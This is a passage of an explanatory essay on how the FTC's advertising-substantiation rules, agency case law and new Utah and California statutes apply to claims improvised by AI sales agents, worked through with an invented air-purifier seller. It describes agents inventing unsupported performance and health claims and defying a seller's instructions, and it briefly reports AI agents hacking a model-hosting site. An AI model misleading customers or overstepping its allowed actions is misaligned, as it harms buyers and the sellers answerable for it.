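# Advertising Substantiation and the Claims AI Sales Agents Make

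## The reasonable-basis rule and how an AI sales agent makes claims

Advertising substantiation requires a seller to have evidence for a factual claim about a product before making it. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency that polices deceptive marketing, has enforced this requirement since the early 1970s, and Canada and the United Kingdom have comparable rules. Lawyers call the evidence substantiation, and a reasonable basis is the amount and kind of evidence the law requires for a particular claim. The requirement developed around advertisements that people wrote, reviewed and approved before the public saw them.

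An AI sales agent is a language-model system that talks with customers for a seller, recommends products and answers questions about them. The deployer is the business that makes the agent available to customers, and the vendor is the company that supplies the agent or its underlying model. The agent composes its sentences during the conversation, so many of its statements are improvised claims, which no person approved beforehand. Whether a rule about prior evidence can govern these claims depends on what the rule requires and how the agent produces them.

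Take an invented seller of air purifiers that holds a single test report. In the test, its device removed 95% of smoke particles in 30 minutes in a room of 20 m². The seller's AI sales agent tells customers four things:

- the purifier removed 95% of smoke particles in 30 minutes in a 20 m² room;
- it works as well in a 40 m² room;
- "studies show" that it is the best purifier;
- it should help a child's asthma.

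### Deception under Section 5

Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act makes "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce unlawful. Congress added this language, which protects consumers directly, in 1938. According to Shafer (1986), in *Developing Rational Standards for an Advertising Substantiation Policy*, the original Act of 1914 covered only unfair methods of competition, and courts required the FTC to show that an untruthful advertisement had harmed competitors.

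Congress did not define deception. The FTC (1983) drew a working definition from decided cases and set it out in the Policy Statement on Deception, a letter to a congressional committee. Under this definition, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions.

Deception requires a representation, omission or practice that is likely to mislead, but the FTC need not show that a customer was actually misled. Spoken claims count as well as written ones. The agency had already applied the same reasoning to sales presentations for encyclopedias and oral statements in land sales, so applying it to a typed chat would be a small extension. The FTC judges the net impression, meaning the overall message a reasonable customer takes from the whole exchange, which can mislead even if each sentence is true. An omission counts when it leaves out a qualification that the claim needs, as when an agent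 quotes the 95% figure without the room size.

The FTC then considers how a customer acting reasonably in the circumstances would understand the claim. A seller is not liable for every outlandish misreading, and the FTC's stock example is the person who believes that all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. But if a claim has two reasonable meanings and one is false, the seller is liable for the false one. When a seller targets a particular group, such as children or the terminally ill, the FTC considers how a reasonable member of that group would react. This part of the test may be more specific in a conversation, since a parent who asks about a child's asthma has told the agent which group they belong to.

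The claim must also be material, meaning likely to affect what the customer buys or does. The FTC presumes that express claims, those stated directly, are material. It also treats claims as material if they significantly involve health or safety, and usually if they concern a central characteristic, such as what the product does or costs.

None of the three conditions concerns what the seller knew or intended, but intent makes the FTC's proof easier. The agency presumes that a reading is reasonable if the seller meant to convey it, and it infers that an implied claim is material if the seller meant to make it. The FTC may be unable to rely on intent in these ways when a claim is improvised, because nobody at the company had the sentence in mind. Even the presumption that express claims are material fits improvised claims slightly less well, since it assumes that a business promotes the points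 it believes customers care about. This makes little difference in practice, because most claims that matter in a sales chat concern performance, price or health. Often the customer has also asked the question, which is good evidence that the answer mattered.

In July 2026 the FTC (2026) proposed a policy statement under which AI companies that distort their systems' outputs for undisclosed ideological ends could be deceiving consumers. The proposal addresses what AI companies lead people to expect of their models, not what a retailer's agent tells a customer about a purifier. The older statements remain the relevant guidance for the agent's claims.

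### The duty to hold evidence first

The FTC announced the reasonable-basis rule in July 1972, in a decision called *Pfizer, Inc.* The drug company had advertised a sunburn product, Un-Burn, with the claims that it "anesthetizes nerves" and "relieves pain fast". According to *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, a 1973 note in the Duke Law Journal, the agency's staff argued that Pfizer had acted unfairly by advertising without well-controlled scientific studies. The Commission held that such studies were not always necessary, but that making a positive claim without some prior reasonable basis was unfair, whether or not the product performed as advertised. It wanted manufacturers to gather evidence in advance so that they, rather than the customers who relied on their promises, would bear the risk of a product not working as promised. It also considered unsupported claims unfair to competitors,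 who could lose sales because of them.

Hobbs, who helped draft the opinion as an adviser to the FTC's chairman, recalls that it relied on the agency's little-used power over unfair practices. Twelve years later, the FTC (1984) restated the rule in a policy statement on substantiation and based it on deception as well. An objective claim is a statement about a product that evidence could show to be true or false. In the FTC's view, every such claim implies that the seller has a reasonable basis for it, and customers would rely on the claim less if they knew the seller had none. A seller who makes an objective claim without evidence has therefore misrepresented the basis for it, even if the product works.

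These two justifications could lead to different results for AI sales agents. The argument from deception depends on what customers expect. The FTC assumes that they expect a claim to have a reasonable basis unless evidence suggests otherwise. If surveys showed that people treat a chatbot's remarks as guesses, a deployer could argue that customers never received the second message. The argument from risk would still apply, because a customer who buys the wrong purifier loses money whatever they thought of the chatbot. Shafer treated deception as the only proper setting for the doctrine, which would make the rule more vulnerable to evidence of low expectations.

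The 1984 statement requires a seller to "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis for a claim before disseminating it. For a printed advertisement, someone reads the test report, writes the copy and sends it to the printer. An agent disseminates a claim when the sentence appears on the customer's screen, perhaps a few seconds after the question. Possession is still simple to check, since the seller either had the report at that moment or did not, but reliance is harder. Suppose the agent states a figure from its model's general knowledge, and the figure happens to match a report that the seller holds but the agent never had access to. The seller possessed the evidence, but it is doubtful that anyone or anything relied on it.

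The duty covers objective claims, whether stated or implied. It does not cover puffery, which is praise too vague or exaggerated for a reasonable customer to treat as fact. The FTC also generally leaves alone subjective claims about taste, feel, appearance or smell, and honest opinions whose source and limits the customer understands. However, the FTC refused to treat "electronic miracle" as puffery for a television antenna, because the words lent weight to other grossly exaggerated claims about the device. An opinion becomes actionable if its holder does not honestly hold it, if it misstates its basis, or if customers reasonably hear a fact in it. Language models often soften statements with "I think" or "should", but that phrasing alone does not exempt a claim from the rule.

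How much evidence is enough varies from claim to claim. The FTC's 1984 statement has six factors:

- the type of claim;
- the product;
- the consequences if the claim is false;
- the benefits if the claim is true;
- the cost of developing substantiation;
- the amount of substantiation that experts in the field consider reasonable.

The list in *Pfizer* was slightly different and included how much consumers were likely to rely on the claim and how accessible the evidence was. Both lists weigh costs against benefits. A safety claim about a dangerous product needs strong evidence, and perhaps only scientific or medical tests will do. A performance claim that would at worst waste a small sum needs less, and the Commission accepted in *Pfizer* that a literature review or the informed judgment of experts might be enough. *The Pfizer Reasonable Basis Test*, an early note, objects that under such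 a flexible test an advertiser could weigh every factor conscientiously and the FTC could weigh the same factors and reach the opposite result. This is harder for an AI sales agent, which faces an open-ended stream of claims and has no reliable way to decide during a chat which of them need a clinical trial. A marketing department can take a week and ask a lawyer about one slogan.

An establishment claim states or implies a particular level of proof, such as "tests prove", "doctors recommend" or "studies show", and the seller must have at least that proof. Courts have upheld demanding versions of this rule. In *Bristol-Myers Company v. Federal Trade Commission* (1984), the Second Circuit upheld an order that barred the company from claiming that superiority over rival painkillers was established unless it had two or more adequate and well-controlled clinical investigations. That two-study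 requirement applies to non-prescription painkillers and is not a general rule.

Health claims must meet their own standard, "competent and reliable scientific evidence". FTC orders have usually defined this as tests, studies or other research that qualified people conduct and evaluate objectively, using procedures their profession accepts as accurate. The evidence needed depends on the claim. When FTC orders began to specify double-blind, placebo-controlled studies for certain claims, Arnold & Porter's *Has the FTC Changed the Game on Advertising Substantiation* (2011) called it an open question whether the agency had changed the standard itself. Davis+Gilbert's *The FTC's "Reasonable Basis" Standard Has Evolved for Disease Efficacy Claims* (2019) later advised advertisers that a claim to treat a disease needs human clinical testing, with expert opinion guiding how many randomized trials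 are enough.

### False claims, unsupported claims and late evidence

The FTC can charge that a claim about a product is false, or that the seller lacked a reasonable basis for making it. The second charge concerns what evidence the seller had and when, rather than the product itself, so an unsupported claim violates the rule even if it turns out to be true.

A charge that an advertising claim lacks support is, in form, a charge that the seller misdescribed its own evidence. The FTC's complaint in *In the Matter of Honeywell Inc* (1998) illustrates this. Honeywell had advertised that its air purifier filter could remove 99.97% of impurities such as mold spores and dust mite allergens from the air inside a home. The FTC alleged that Honeywell had made claims about the air people breathe under household conditions, that in doing so it had also represented that it had a reasonable basis for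 them, and that it had no such basis, which made that representation false or misleading.

The 99.97% figure was real, but it described only the share of particles that the filter caught out of those that passed through it. How clean a room becomes also depends on how much air the device processes, what the pollutant is and how fast more of it arrives. Without having to show what a Honeywell purifier achieved in an actual bedroom, the FTC could therefore argue that the figure did not support the claim. The FTC (1998) closed the matter with a consent order, so no judge tested its allegations.

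This route shifts work from the agency to the seller, which has to produce its evidence. The Duke note doubted that Congress had authorised so much. In the debates on the 1938 amendment, Senator Wheeler, one of its sponsors, said that the FTC could investigate statements of fact that might be shown true or false, and nothing suggested that a true statement could be unlawful because the seller lacked evidence for it. The objection has some historical support, but courts left the rule in place, and by 1986 Shafer reported that nearly all of the FTC's deceptive-advertising cases relied on it at least in part.

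The date of the evidence does not matter when the charge is that a claim is false, but a later test cannot undo a violation for lack of substantiation, which is complete once the seller makes the claim without adequate support. The FTC reserves discretion to consider later evidence when deciding whether a case is worth bringing, whether the evidence the seller already had was adequate, and how broad an order should be.

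Suppose the purifier seller discovers its agent's statement about 40 m² rooms, commissions a test in a room of that size and gets 95% again. It has still broken the rule in every earlier conversation where the agent made the claim. The FTC might well decline to sue, because it often considers a complaint inappropriate when later evidence proves the claim true. But the seller could not present the new test as the basis it lacked at the time, since the FTC considers later evidence only to the extent that it helps it assess evidence that already existed when the claim was made.

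### How an agent composes an answer

Most commercial agents combine a model, instructions, a search over the seller's data, some software tools and a check on the output. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) describes one such agent, Javo, in detail. Javo ran on 100 websites between May and September 2026, alongside a general-purpose model with the same surrounding software. Tannenbaum founded the company that operates Javo, so the sales results call for some caution. The description of the agent's parts is still useful, because an unsupported claim can enter at each of them.

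The model has learned from large quantities of text to predict what comes next, and it writes a reply one fragment at a time. That text included a great deal about air purifiers, most of it about other companies' products. Javo's developers started from Qwen3-32B, an open-weight model, and trained it further on 4.6 million commercial conversations. They then showed it pairs of seller replies from similar points in a conversation and adjusted it towards the reply that preceded a booking, a lead or a stated wish to buy. This method alone cannot separate replies that succeeded because they were accurate from those that succeeded because they promised too much.

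Tannenbaum's remedy was 34,000 training examples about constraints, including a ban on claims absent from the catalogue. On a test of whether agents follow a store's policies while handling customer requests, the original model passed 65% of the tasks. It passed 58% after sales training without the constraint examples and 73% after sales training with them. The test does not measure product claims, so the evidence is indirect, but it suggests that training a model to sell can make it follow rules less reliably unless the developer works to prevent this.

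When a customer sends a message, the system gives the model written instructions along with the conversation so far. Javo's instructions include the line "Only state facts found in the catalog, availability, price and policy tools." Such an instruction makes a compliant answer more likely but does not guarantee one. Instructions can also be the source of an unsupported claim. If a deployer tells its agent to present the purifier as the best on the market, the deployer has written the claim itself and the agent only rewords it.

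The system then searches the seller's catalogue and gives the model the passages it finds. Grounding means supplying this source material and requiring the agent's statements to rest on it. The search can return the page for a different purifier, or the sentence with the 95% figure but not the one with the room size. Javo refreshed its copy of each site's data every 24 hours, so a corrected product page might take a day to reach customers. The catalogue may also contain claims that nobody can support, perhaps copied from a manufacturer's brochure, and a well-grounded agent will repeat them.

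Javo's tools let the model search the catalogue, fetch an item, check availability, read a policy, fill a basket or start a booking, record a sales lead, and pass the customer to a person. None was specifically for opening a test report. If the product data does not answer a customer's question, the agent should say so or hand over the conversation, but it may instead make up a plausible answer. Even when every retrieved passage is correct, the model can make an unsupported claim by dropping a condition, merging two facts or applying a result from one room to another.

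The output filter is the last step and inspects the draft before the customer sees it. Tannenbaum's filter compared prices, discounts and policy statements with the site's data and looked for pressure tactics such as false scarcity, but it did not check claims about how well a product performs. Those claims are harder to check because a price only has to match the database, whereas "works as well in a larger room" has to be compared with the meaning of a test result. The system also logged any reply that took more than eight seconds as a timeout, which left no time for a person to approve the wording.

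Tannenbaum's auditors later read samples of the conversations and marked a claim as unsupported if the site's data on that day did not support it. The legal standard depends instead on the evidence the seller holds. An agent that repeats "relieves asthma" from a catalogue entry passes the audit, but its deployer may still have broken the law. A deployer that wants the two standards to match needs a substantiation file recording which claims it can support, with what evidence and within what limits, and an agent that works from that file as well as the catalogue.

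### Classifying the purifier claims

The tested result is an express, objective claim, and the seller has support for it. One properly run test is probably enough for a claim about particle removal, since a misled buyer would mainly lose the price of the device, though that depends on what experts in air cleaning consider adequate. Rewording the claim can easily take it beyond what the test supports. "Removes 95% of smoke" does so because smoke contains gases that a particle count does not measure.

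The statement about the 40 m² room is express and objective too, and the seller has nothing to support it. Simple arithmetic suggests that it is also false. If the air mixes evenly and the purifier does all the cleaning, the share of particles left after a time *t* is

share left = e^(−*Qt*/*V*)

where *Q* is the volume of clean air that the device delivers per hour and *V* is the volume of the room. In the test, 5% of the particles were left after 30 minutes. A room with twice the floor area and the same ceiling height has twice the volume, which halves the exponent, so the share left after 30 minutes is the square root of 0.05, or about 22%. The purifier would remove roughly 78% of the particles in half an hour and would need a full hour to reach 95%. An engineer's calculation along these lines, done beforehand, might be a reasonable basis for that weaker claim. The agent's version repeats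 the mistake that the FTC alleged against Honeywell, which was to carry a sound figure into conditions where it does not hold.

On its own, "the best purifier" might pass as puffery. In 1936 Senator Wheeler gave nearly the same example, of a manufacturer who honestly calls his rayon the best in the world, and thought the FTC could ordinarily do nothing about it. Adding "studies show" makes the sentence a comparative establishment claim, so the seller needs more than one study comparing its purifier with others. The seller has only one test of one device. The FTC could charge that the claim lacks support and, if no such studies exist anywhere, that it is also false.

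The asthma statement is an objective health claim even though it uses the word "should". A test that counts smoke particles doesn't directly measure a child's symptoms. In its Honeywell complaint, the FTC said that relief depends on, among other things, the source and severity of a person's allergies and whether the allergens stay airborne. The FTC described its final orders against sellers of ozone-generating air cleaners as requiring competent and reliable scientific evidence for any claim that an air cleaner prevents or relieves asthma. Kelley Drye's *FTC Continues to Target Health-Related Advertising* describes a settlement over similar claims by a company that sold vacuum cleaners and air purifiers. The purifier may help some children, which would make the claim difficult to prove false. It is much easier to show that the seller had no adequate evidence when its agent made the claim.

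An agent built like Javo could produce all four statements. The tested result would come from the catalogue. The model might write the other three when the retrieved text has no answer for a customer who mentions a large living room, asks how the device compares with its rivals, or worries about a child's breathing. A filter confined to prices, discounts, policies and pressure tactics would probably let those three through. Tannenbaum limited health claims to wording already in the seller's product data, but describes that limit only for beauty and food sites.

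## First view: the seller answers for everything its agent says

On this view, the purifier company made all four claims itself, even though nobody there wrote them or read them first. A business that uses an AI sales agent keeps the revenue the agent brings in, so it should also bear the consequences when the agent promises too much. People who hold this view add that the problem is old. Door-to-door salespeople also made claims that head office had not approved, and sometimes had banned, and American courts held their employers responsible.

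### Salespeople who departed from the script

The closest human parallel to an agent that ignores its instructions is the Second Circuit's *Standard Distributors, Inc. et al. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1954). The company sold over 160,000 sets of the New Standard Encyclopedia through more than 2,000 salesmen. Some salesmen told householders that the company had picked them, as prominent people in their community, to receive the books free in return for a letter of recommendation. They said the householder only had to pay for a loose-leaf supplement, at $3.95 to $8.05 a year for ten years. In fact, that payment included the price of the encyclopedia.

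The company had worked hard to stop this. It investigated and trained recruits, and made each one sign a pledge, on pain of dismissal, not to say the books were free. It repeated the instructions in print several times a year. Salesmen had to show every customer the written contract, which carried a notice in heavy type that nothing in the offer was free. They earned a $4 bonus on each fully paid sale, and lost that bonus and two others when a customer cancelled. The FTC found nothing to suggest that these efforts were not "earnest and honest".

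The company argued that salesmen who broke the pledge had acted outside their authority. All three judges rejected this defence. The salesmen had authority to sell the books, their false statements helped to make the sales, and the company took the proceeds. The court held that "unsuccessful efforts by the principal to prevent such misrepresentations" did not exempt the company from the FTC Act. Witnesses for the FTC described about 31 instances over some nine years, or roughly one for every 5,000 sets sold, and the court thought this enough to show a pattern. It accepted that a company's precautions might persuade the FTC not to bring a case, but said they were no defence once the FTC had brought one.

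The same court had rejected refunds as a defence ten years earlier. In *Parke, Austin & Lipscomb, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (1944), another case about books, the sellers had cancelled the contract and returned the money whenever a buyer complained of misrepresentation. The court said that "however unauthorized the offending conduct of the salesmen may have been", it still exposed their employers to an FTC order.

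Abel Goodman, who traded as "Weavers' Guild" and sold a home-study course in mending cloth through as many as 80 salespeople, tried a different defence. He argued that they were independent contractors, as his books and their agreements recorded, and that he had no control over how they worked. In *Goodman v. Federal Trade Commission* (1957), the Ninth Circuit declined to concern itself with "the refinements of common-law definitions" when applying a statute meant to stamp out deceptive selling. The salespeople appeared to the public to be Goodman's agents, because they carried credentials naming them as his representatives, customers contracted with him, and he mailed the course.

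The court also noted that a salesperson received $22.50 of the $35 price, a commission it thought likely to encourage questionable practices. Sales training like Javo's can similarly encourage such practices in an AI agent.

A more recent case most closely resembles the position of a deployer that buys its agent from a vendor. John Stefanchik promoted a method of making money from privately held mortgages, and a separate company, Atlas Marketing, ran the telephone sales. Atlas's callers told people they could make $3,000 to $5,000 per deal by working five to ten hours a week, and sold them programmes for $3,000 to more than $8,000. When the FTC surveyed Stefanchik's customers, one of 380 who had bought the programme and not received a refund reported making money on a mortgage deal.

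In *FTC v. Stefanchik* (2009), the Ninth Circuit held Stefanchik's company, Beringer, liable for what Atlas's telemarketers said. The court rejected the defense that Stefanchik and Beringer had made no calls and that Atlas was an independent legal entity solely responsible for the scripts and the callers. Atlas called itself "The Stefanchik Organization", sold only their products, and put Stefanchik's picture and signature on much of its material, which he had the right to review. He also acknowledged that customers often saw the two businesses as one.

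Stefanchik was also personally liable, which required more proof. The FTC had to show that he took part in the deception or had authority to control it, and that he knew of the false claims, was recklessly indifferent to their truth, or deliberately avoided finding out. His lawyer had read the telephone scripts and told him he needed to substantiate the sales claims, and coaches the programme provided to buyers had warned him that the callers were misleading people. The trial court entered judgment for $17,775,369 against him and Beringer together, and the appeal court affirmed it.

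Later that year the Ninth Circuit (2009) relied on *Stefanchik* in a case against sellers who had hired outside call centres but kept control of the product, the scripts and quality assurance. A deployer that rents an agent from a vendor usually keeps similar control. It chooses the products, supplies the catalogue, and puts its own name at the top of the chat window.

### Actual and apparent authority

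Two kinds of authority explain these results. An agent has actual authority to do what the principal, the person or business it acts for, has permitted. It has apparent authority to do what outsiders reasonably believe the principal has permitted, based on how the principal presents the agent. A salesman who promises a free encyclopedia against orders lacks actual authority but has apparent authority, because the company sent him out to describe and sell the books and the householder doesn't know about his pledge. Either kind of authority is enough to make the principal liable under the FTC Act.

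The purifier seller might instruct its AI sales agent never to discuss illness. If the agent then tells a parent that the purifier should help a child's asthma, it does so without actual authority. The instruction doesn't affect the agent's apparent authority, because the parent sees an assistant on the seller's own website answering a question about the seller's product. A visible notice that the agent cannot advise on health would protect the seller better than a hidden instruction. But the encyclopedia company lost even though it had a visible notice just above the line where the customer signed.

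Learned Hand, one of the three judges in *Standard Distributors*, thought the rule was just. In his view, the principal has chosen the agent for a venture from which the principal hopes to gain, so it is fair to "impose upon him the risk that the agent may exceed his instructions". This reason does not depend on the customer's beliefs. Some lawyers explained apparent authority by the customer's reliance on appearances, but Hand pointed out that principals can be liable to people who never relied on the agent's authority.

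This reasoning applies easily to AI sales agents. The deployer selects the system, writes its instructions and keeps the revenue, while the customer has no say in these decisions. The deployer can also store and search every conversation, whereas an encyclopedia company in the 1950s learned what a salesman had said in someone's living room only if someone reported it. But the deployer can't deter software from misconduct by threatening dismissal or a lost bonus, as it could with a person. That arguably strengthens the case for making the company liable, since nobody else in the conversation would respond to the penalty.

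Hand added that apparent authority had limits, though these were "vaguely left open". A customer who spends an hour coaxing the agent into promising that the purifier cures asthma can hardly believe that the company stands behind the promise. A manufacturer also does not automatically answer for every shop that sells its goods. In *Goodman*, the Ninth Circuit quoted an earlier decision that set apart retail merchants and local car dealers because they run their own businesses. The maker of a purifier might therefore not be responsible for what a retailer's AI agent says about the product, but the retailer would be.

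The rule is also broader under the FTC Act than under some related laws. In *Charles Jones v. Royal Administration Services* (2018), the Ninth Circuit held that Royal was not liable under the Telephone Consumer Protection Act, which restricts telemarketing calls, for unlawful calls made by another company's telemarketers. The telemarketers had no actual authority to place those calls, and Royal had too little control over how they did their work. The deployer of an AI sales agent could therefore face a stricter rule when the FTC sues than when a customer sues under another statute.

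### From salespeople to software

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), which enforces consumer law, published *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* on 9 March 2026. The guidance says that businesses are responsible for an AI agent's conduct just as they would be for an employee's, even if another company designed or supplies the agent. For example, an agent that handles customer queries must answer accurately about prices, products and rights. The CMA also advises businesses to train, test and monitor their agents, but it does not say that these steps are a defence.

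The law firm Cooley concludes in *AI Agents and Consumer Law* that correcting an agent's behaviour does not excuse earlier breaches, which matches the American rule that later evidence cannot cure an unsupported claim. It also concludes that responsibility falls on the business deploying the agent, not the company that designed or trained the model. This goes further than the CMA, which wrote that a deployer cannot pass its responsibility to a supplier but left open whether the supplier has any of its own.

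A Canadian tribunal had reached a similar result two years earlier. On 11 November 2022, the day their grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares for a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to a page where the airline stated that it would not consider requests after travel. Moffatt bought the tickets and applied for the reduced fare within the week. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not settle the claim.

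According to the Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot, but did not explain why. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, wrote that Air Canada was in effect describing the chatbot as a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The phrase about a separate legal entity is therefore Rivers's summary of the argument, but later accounts quoted it as the airline's own words, including a BBC article reproduced in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025).

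Rivers held that the chatbot was "still just a part of Air Canada's website", and that it made no difference "whether the information comes from a static page or a chatbot". Customers did not have to check one part of the site against another. He awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, and interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02.

The decision supports this view less strongly than its fame suggests. Hedley (2024), in a mailing-list message titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it low-level and its analysis of the problem superficial. Sookman (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, treated it as an incremental step from older cases about pre-programmed tools. It may be an even smaller step. The conversation took place shortly before the release of ChatGPT, and the airline didn't tell the tribunal how its chatbot worked, so a person may have written the misleading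 reply in advance.

Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which requires a failure to take reasonable care. Rivers found such a failure, but he did not have to decide whether Air Canada would have been liable if it had tested its chatbot thoroughly and the chatbot had still made the mistake. In that situation, a Canadian deployer might defeat a negligence claim, but an American deployer facing an FTC deception charge would lose under *Standard Distributors*.

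A provision of the Utah Code (2024) bars a business accused of breaking state consumer protection law from defending itself on the ground that generative AI "made the violative statement", undertook the act, or was used in furtherance of the violation. The Utah Legislature re-enacted the provision in 2025 through *S.B. 226* and amended it in 2026. The current text, in the Utah Code's *Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), keeps the three original phrases and differs from the 2025 version only in the cross-reference that identifies which consumer statutes it covers. The chapter defines generative AI as a system that simulates conversation and produces "non-scripted outputs" with limited or no human oversight, which fairly describes an agent that improvises claims.

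The Utah Legislature's *S.B. 256* applies a similar rule to libel and slander. If a deployer's agent invents a defect in a competitor's product, the competitor might sue the deployer over the same sentence that misled the customer.

California's version reaches further in one way, because it covers anyone who "developed, modified, or used" the AI, including vendors as well as deployers. The California Legislature passed it as *AB 316*, and it was enacted in October 2025. Under *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". Sales claims did not prompt the law. In *Governor signs bill that will help ensure accountability for AI harm* (Office of Assemblywoman Maggy Krell, 2025), the bill's author spoke of chatbots that had coaxed children into self-harm. But the law's general wording would also cover a buyer who sued over an agent's false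 statement about an air purifier.

The California Senate Judiciary Committee conceded that no defendant was known to have used the autonomy defence successfully, and described the bill as ruling it out in advance. TechNet, a technology trade group, and the California Chamber of Commerce said they understood the aim but feared that courts would read the bill as excluding any evidence about how an AI system behaved, even evidence relevant to causation, foreseeability or another party's share of the fault. The enacted law expressly preserves evidence on all three. A deployer may still argue that its vendor was partly to blame, or that the customer would have bought the purifier anyway.

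The need for such statutes is debatable. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), the law professor Dickinson argues that general-purpose law already handles new technology well and that special statutes tend to do harm: "Fraud is still fraud." This is a good point about deception under the FTC Act, because by 1954 the courts had already rejected the defence that a salesman had disobeyed instructions. The Organization for Social Media Safety, which sponsored the California bill, countered that the public could not wait decades while companies tried out new theories in court. At least for sales claims, the statutes probably do more to prevent legal arguments than to change outcomes.

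The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, took a similar position at a Reuters event on 25 September 2026. PYMNTS's *FTC Chair Says Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions* (2026) reports that he said businesses using AI agents cannot abdicate responsibility when something goes wrong. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* recounts that Ferguson objected to describing agents in human terms, which he saw as an attempt to shield companies from liability. He said nobody would ask "what do we do about the tool?" when a tool does what someone told it to do.

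Ferguson was speaking after a series of security incidents, including one in which OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. He was not discussing what chatbots tell shoppers, and his conference remarks do not bind the FTC. He is also not enthusiastic about AI liability in general, and he dissented from the FTC's order against Rytr, the maker of an AI writing tool. His comparison describes a tool that does what someone told it to do. It leaves out the hardest case, in which an agent does what the seller told it not to do, as the purifier agent may be doing when it brings up asthma.

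### An agent that is not a person

Critics can object that the salesperson cases do not apply to software. In agency law, an agent is a person who agrees to act for someone else, owes that principal duties, and can be sued for breaking them. A language model cannot agree to anything or owe anything, and engineers who call it an agent use the word in another sense. Without an agent, there is no actual or apparent authority, and no rule that attributes the statement to the company. The encyclopedia cases would then be useful comparisons but not precedents.

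The usual reply is that the claim is the seller's own, so responsibility doesn't have to pass from the agent to the seller. A company that prints a false claim on a leaflet has made the claim itself, and nobody asks whether the printing press had authority to make it. Rivers reasoned this way when he treated the chatbot as part of the website. The California Senate Judiciary Committee stated the general principle that "humans are responsible for the harms they cause" however sophisticated or autonomous their tools are. On this reasoning, the seller is worse off because its agent is not a legal person, whereas the encyclopedia company could at least point to a salesman who had broken his word.

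The reply is convincing for a printing press, which prints only what someone gives it. A sales agent that composes a forbidden sentence looks more like a malfunctioning machine, and liability for a malfunction often depends on whether the owner took proper care. A negligence claim like Moffatt's does depend on that. But a misprinted price misleads a shopper as much as a deliberately false one, and the FTC can establish deception without proving carelessness or intent.

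Laws that require intent are even harder to apply. Zweifel-Keegan reports that Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, made this point about computer hacking to a Senate subcommittee. Ohm agreed that an autonomous agent's actions are not independent of its creators, but the main federal hacking statute requires that a person "intentionally access" a computer. The statute may not cover a seller whose software did something nobody intended.

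The salesperson cases also depend less on formal agency than the objection assumes. In *Standard Distributors* the salesmen worked for the company and were not agents of its president, LeRoy Bimstein, but Hand and one colleague kept Bimstein in the order. Hand wrote that much the same argument about risk held "when, as here, no agency exists", because Bimstein controlled what the salesmen should do and say, as far as anyone could. In *Goodman* the court set aside common-law categories in applying the same statute. The judges in both cases had people in mind, so applying their reasoning to software extends it. The extension is modest because they gave weight to who controlled the selling and who profited from it, and a deployer does both.

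Chief Judge Chase agreed that the company was liable but dissented on Bimstein, because he thought it wrong to stigmatise a man for practices "which he did his best to prevent". Even Hand left open whether Bimstein could face penalties if salesmen broke the order without his complicity. The order only told the company and its president to stop. Responsibility without fault is easier to accept when it leads to an order about future conduct than when it leads to a fine for past conduct, and deployers' resistance to this view is probably partly about fines.

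The two theories give the same result for most sales claims. If a customer coaxes the agent into an absurd promise, an agency lawyer would say the promise fell outside the agent's apparent authority, and a lawyer who regards the agent as a tool would say it misled no reasonable customer. The theories differ over opinions. A human salesman who says "I think this is our best model for a nursery" may honestly think so, and the FTC would usually not challenge that opinion. When an AI sales agent produces the same sentence, it may express an opinion that nobody at the company has held. In that case, if the agent is only a tool, the seller has professed a belief it did not have.

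The knowledge test that the Ninth Circuit applied to Stefanchik would usually protect a manager, though not the company, the first time an agent invents a claim, because the manager could not have known about it. That protection weakens once transcripts show the same claim recurring. A manager who reads them and does nothing is in much the same position as Stefanchik after his coaches had warned him.

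### Responsibility without a standard of evidence

If the seller answers for everything its agent says, it is equally responsible for all four purifier claims. The claim about 95% of smoke particles in a 20 m² room is still lawful, because the seller has a test that supports it. Deciding who made a claim therefore doesn't determine how much evidence the claim needed.

That question seldom arose in the cases behind this view. The encyclopedia company had listed the forbidden statements itself, so it already knew whether the books were free. Air Canada's actual policy was on its website. Stefanchik criticised the FTC's survey but produced no competent evidence of customers who had made the promised money. In each case the court or tribunal could compare the statement with facts that were already clear. An AI sales agent asked about a larger room or a child's asthma may make a claim that nobody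 at the company knows to be true or false, and the answers to those two questions need very different kinds of proof.

The newer rules leave the same gap. The CMA asks for accurate answers about products without specifying what evidence a business must hold for them. Utah and California have each barred a defense, but a court must look to other law to decide whether there was a violation. As the California Senate Judiciary Committee noted, plaintiffs must still establish every element of their case.

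Stefanchik's lawyer could read the scripts before telling him which claims to substantiate, but a deployer's lawyer has no script to read. A seller that accepts full responsibility could confine its agent to sentences it has already approved, though this would give up much of the reason for using a language model. It could try to hold evidence for every claim that a customer's question might draw out. Or it could test the agent extensively and argue that the agent's record of staying within the evidence is a reasonable basis for its future claims. Holding the seller responsible gives it a reason to choose carefully among these options, but does not establish which would satisfy the reasonable-basis rule.

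## Second view: the seller needs a reasonable basis for the system, not for each sentence

A seller must have evidence for a claim before making it, but the purifier company cannot look in advance for evidence to support a claim that its agent improvises. It can, however, test the agent beforehand, find out how often and on which subjects the agent goes beyond what the company can support, and correct it. On the second view, a company that has done this well has a reasonable basis for what its agent tells customers, even if the agent occasionally makes a claim that no evidence supports.

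This view is compatible with holding the seller responsible for its agent. It concerns what the seller must have done beforehand, and it draws on how regulators already treat some human speakers whose words nobody can approve in advance.

### Four readings of the duty

The FTC's 1984 policy statement requires a firm to "possess and rely upon" a reasonable basis for its objective claims before disseminating them. For an agent that improvises, there are at least four ways to read that duty:

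- **Script reading:** the agent may use only sentences that the seller has approved and can support.
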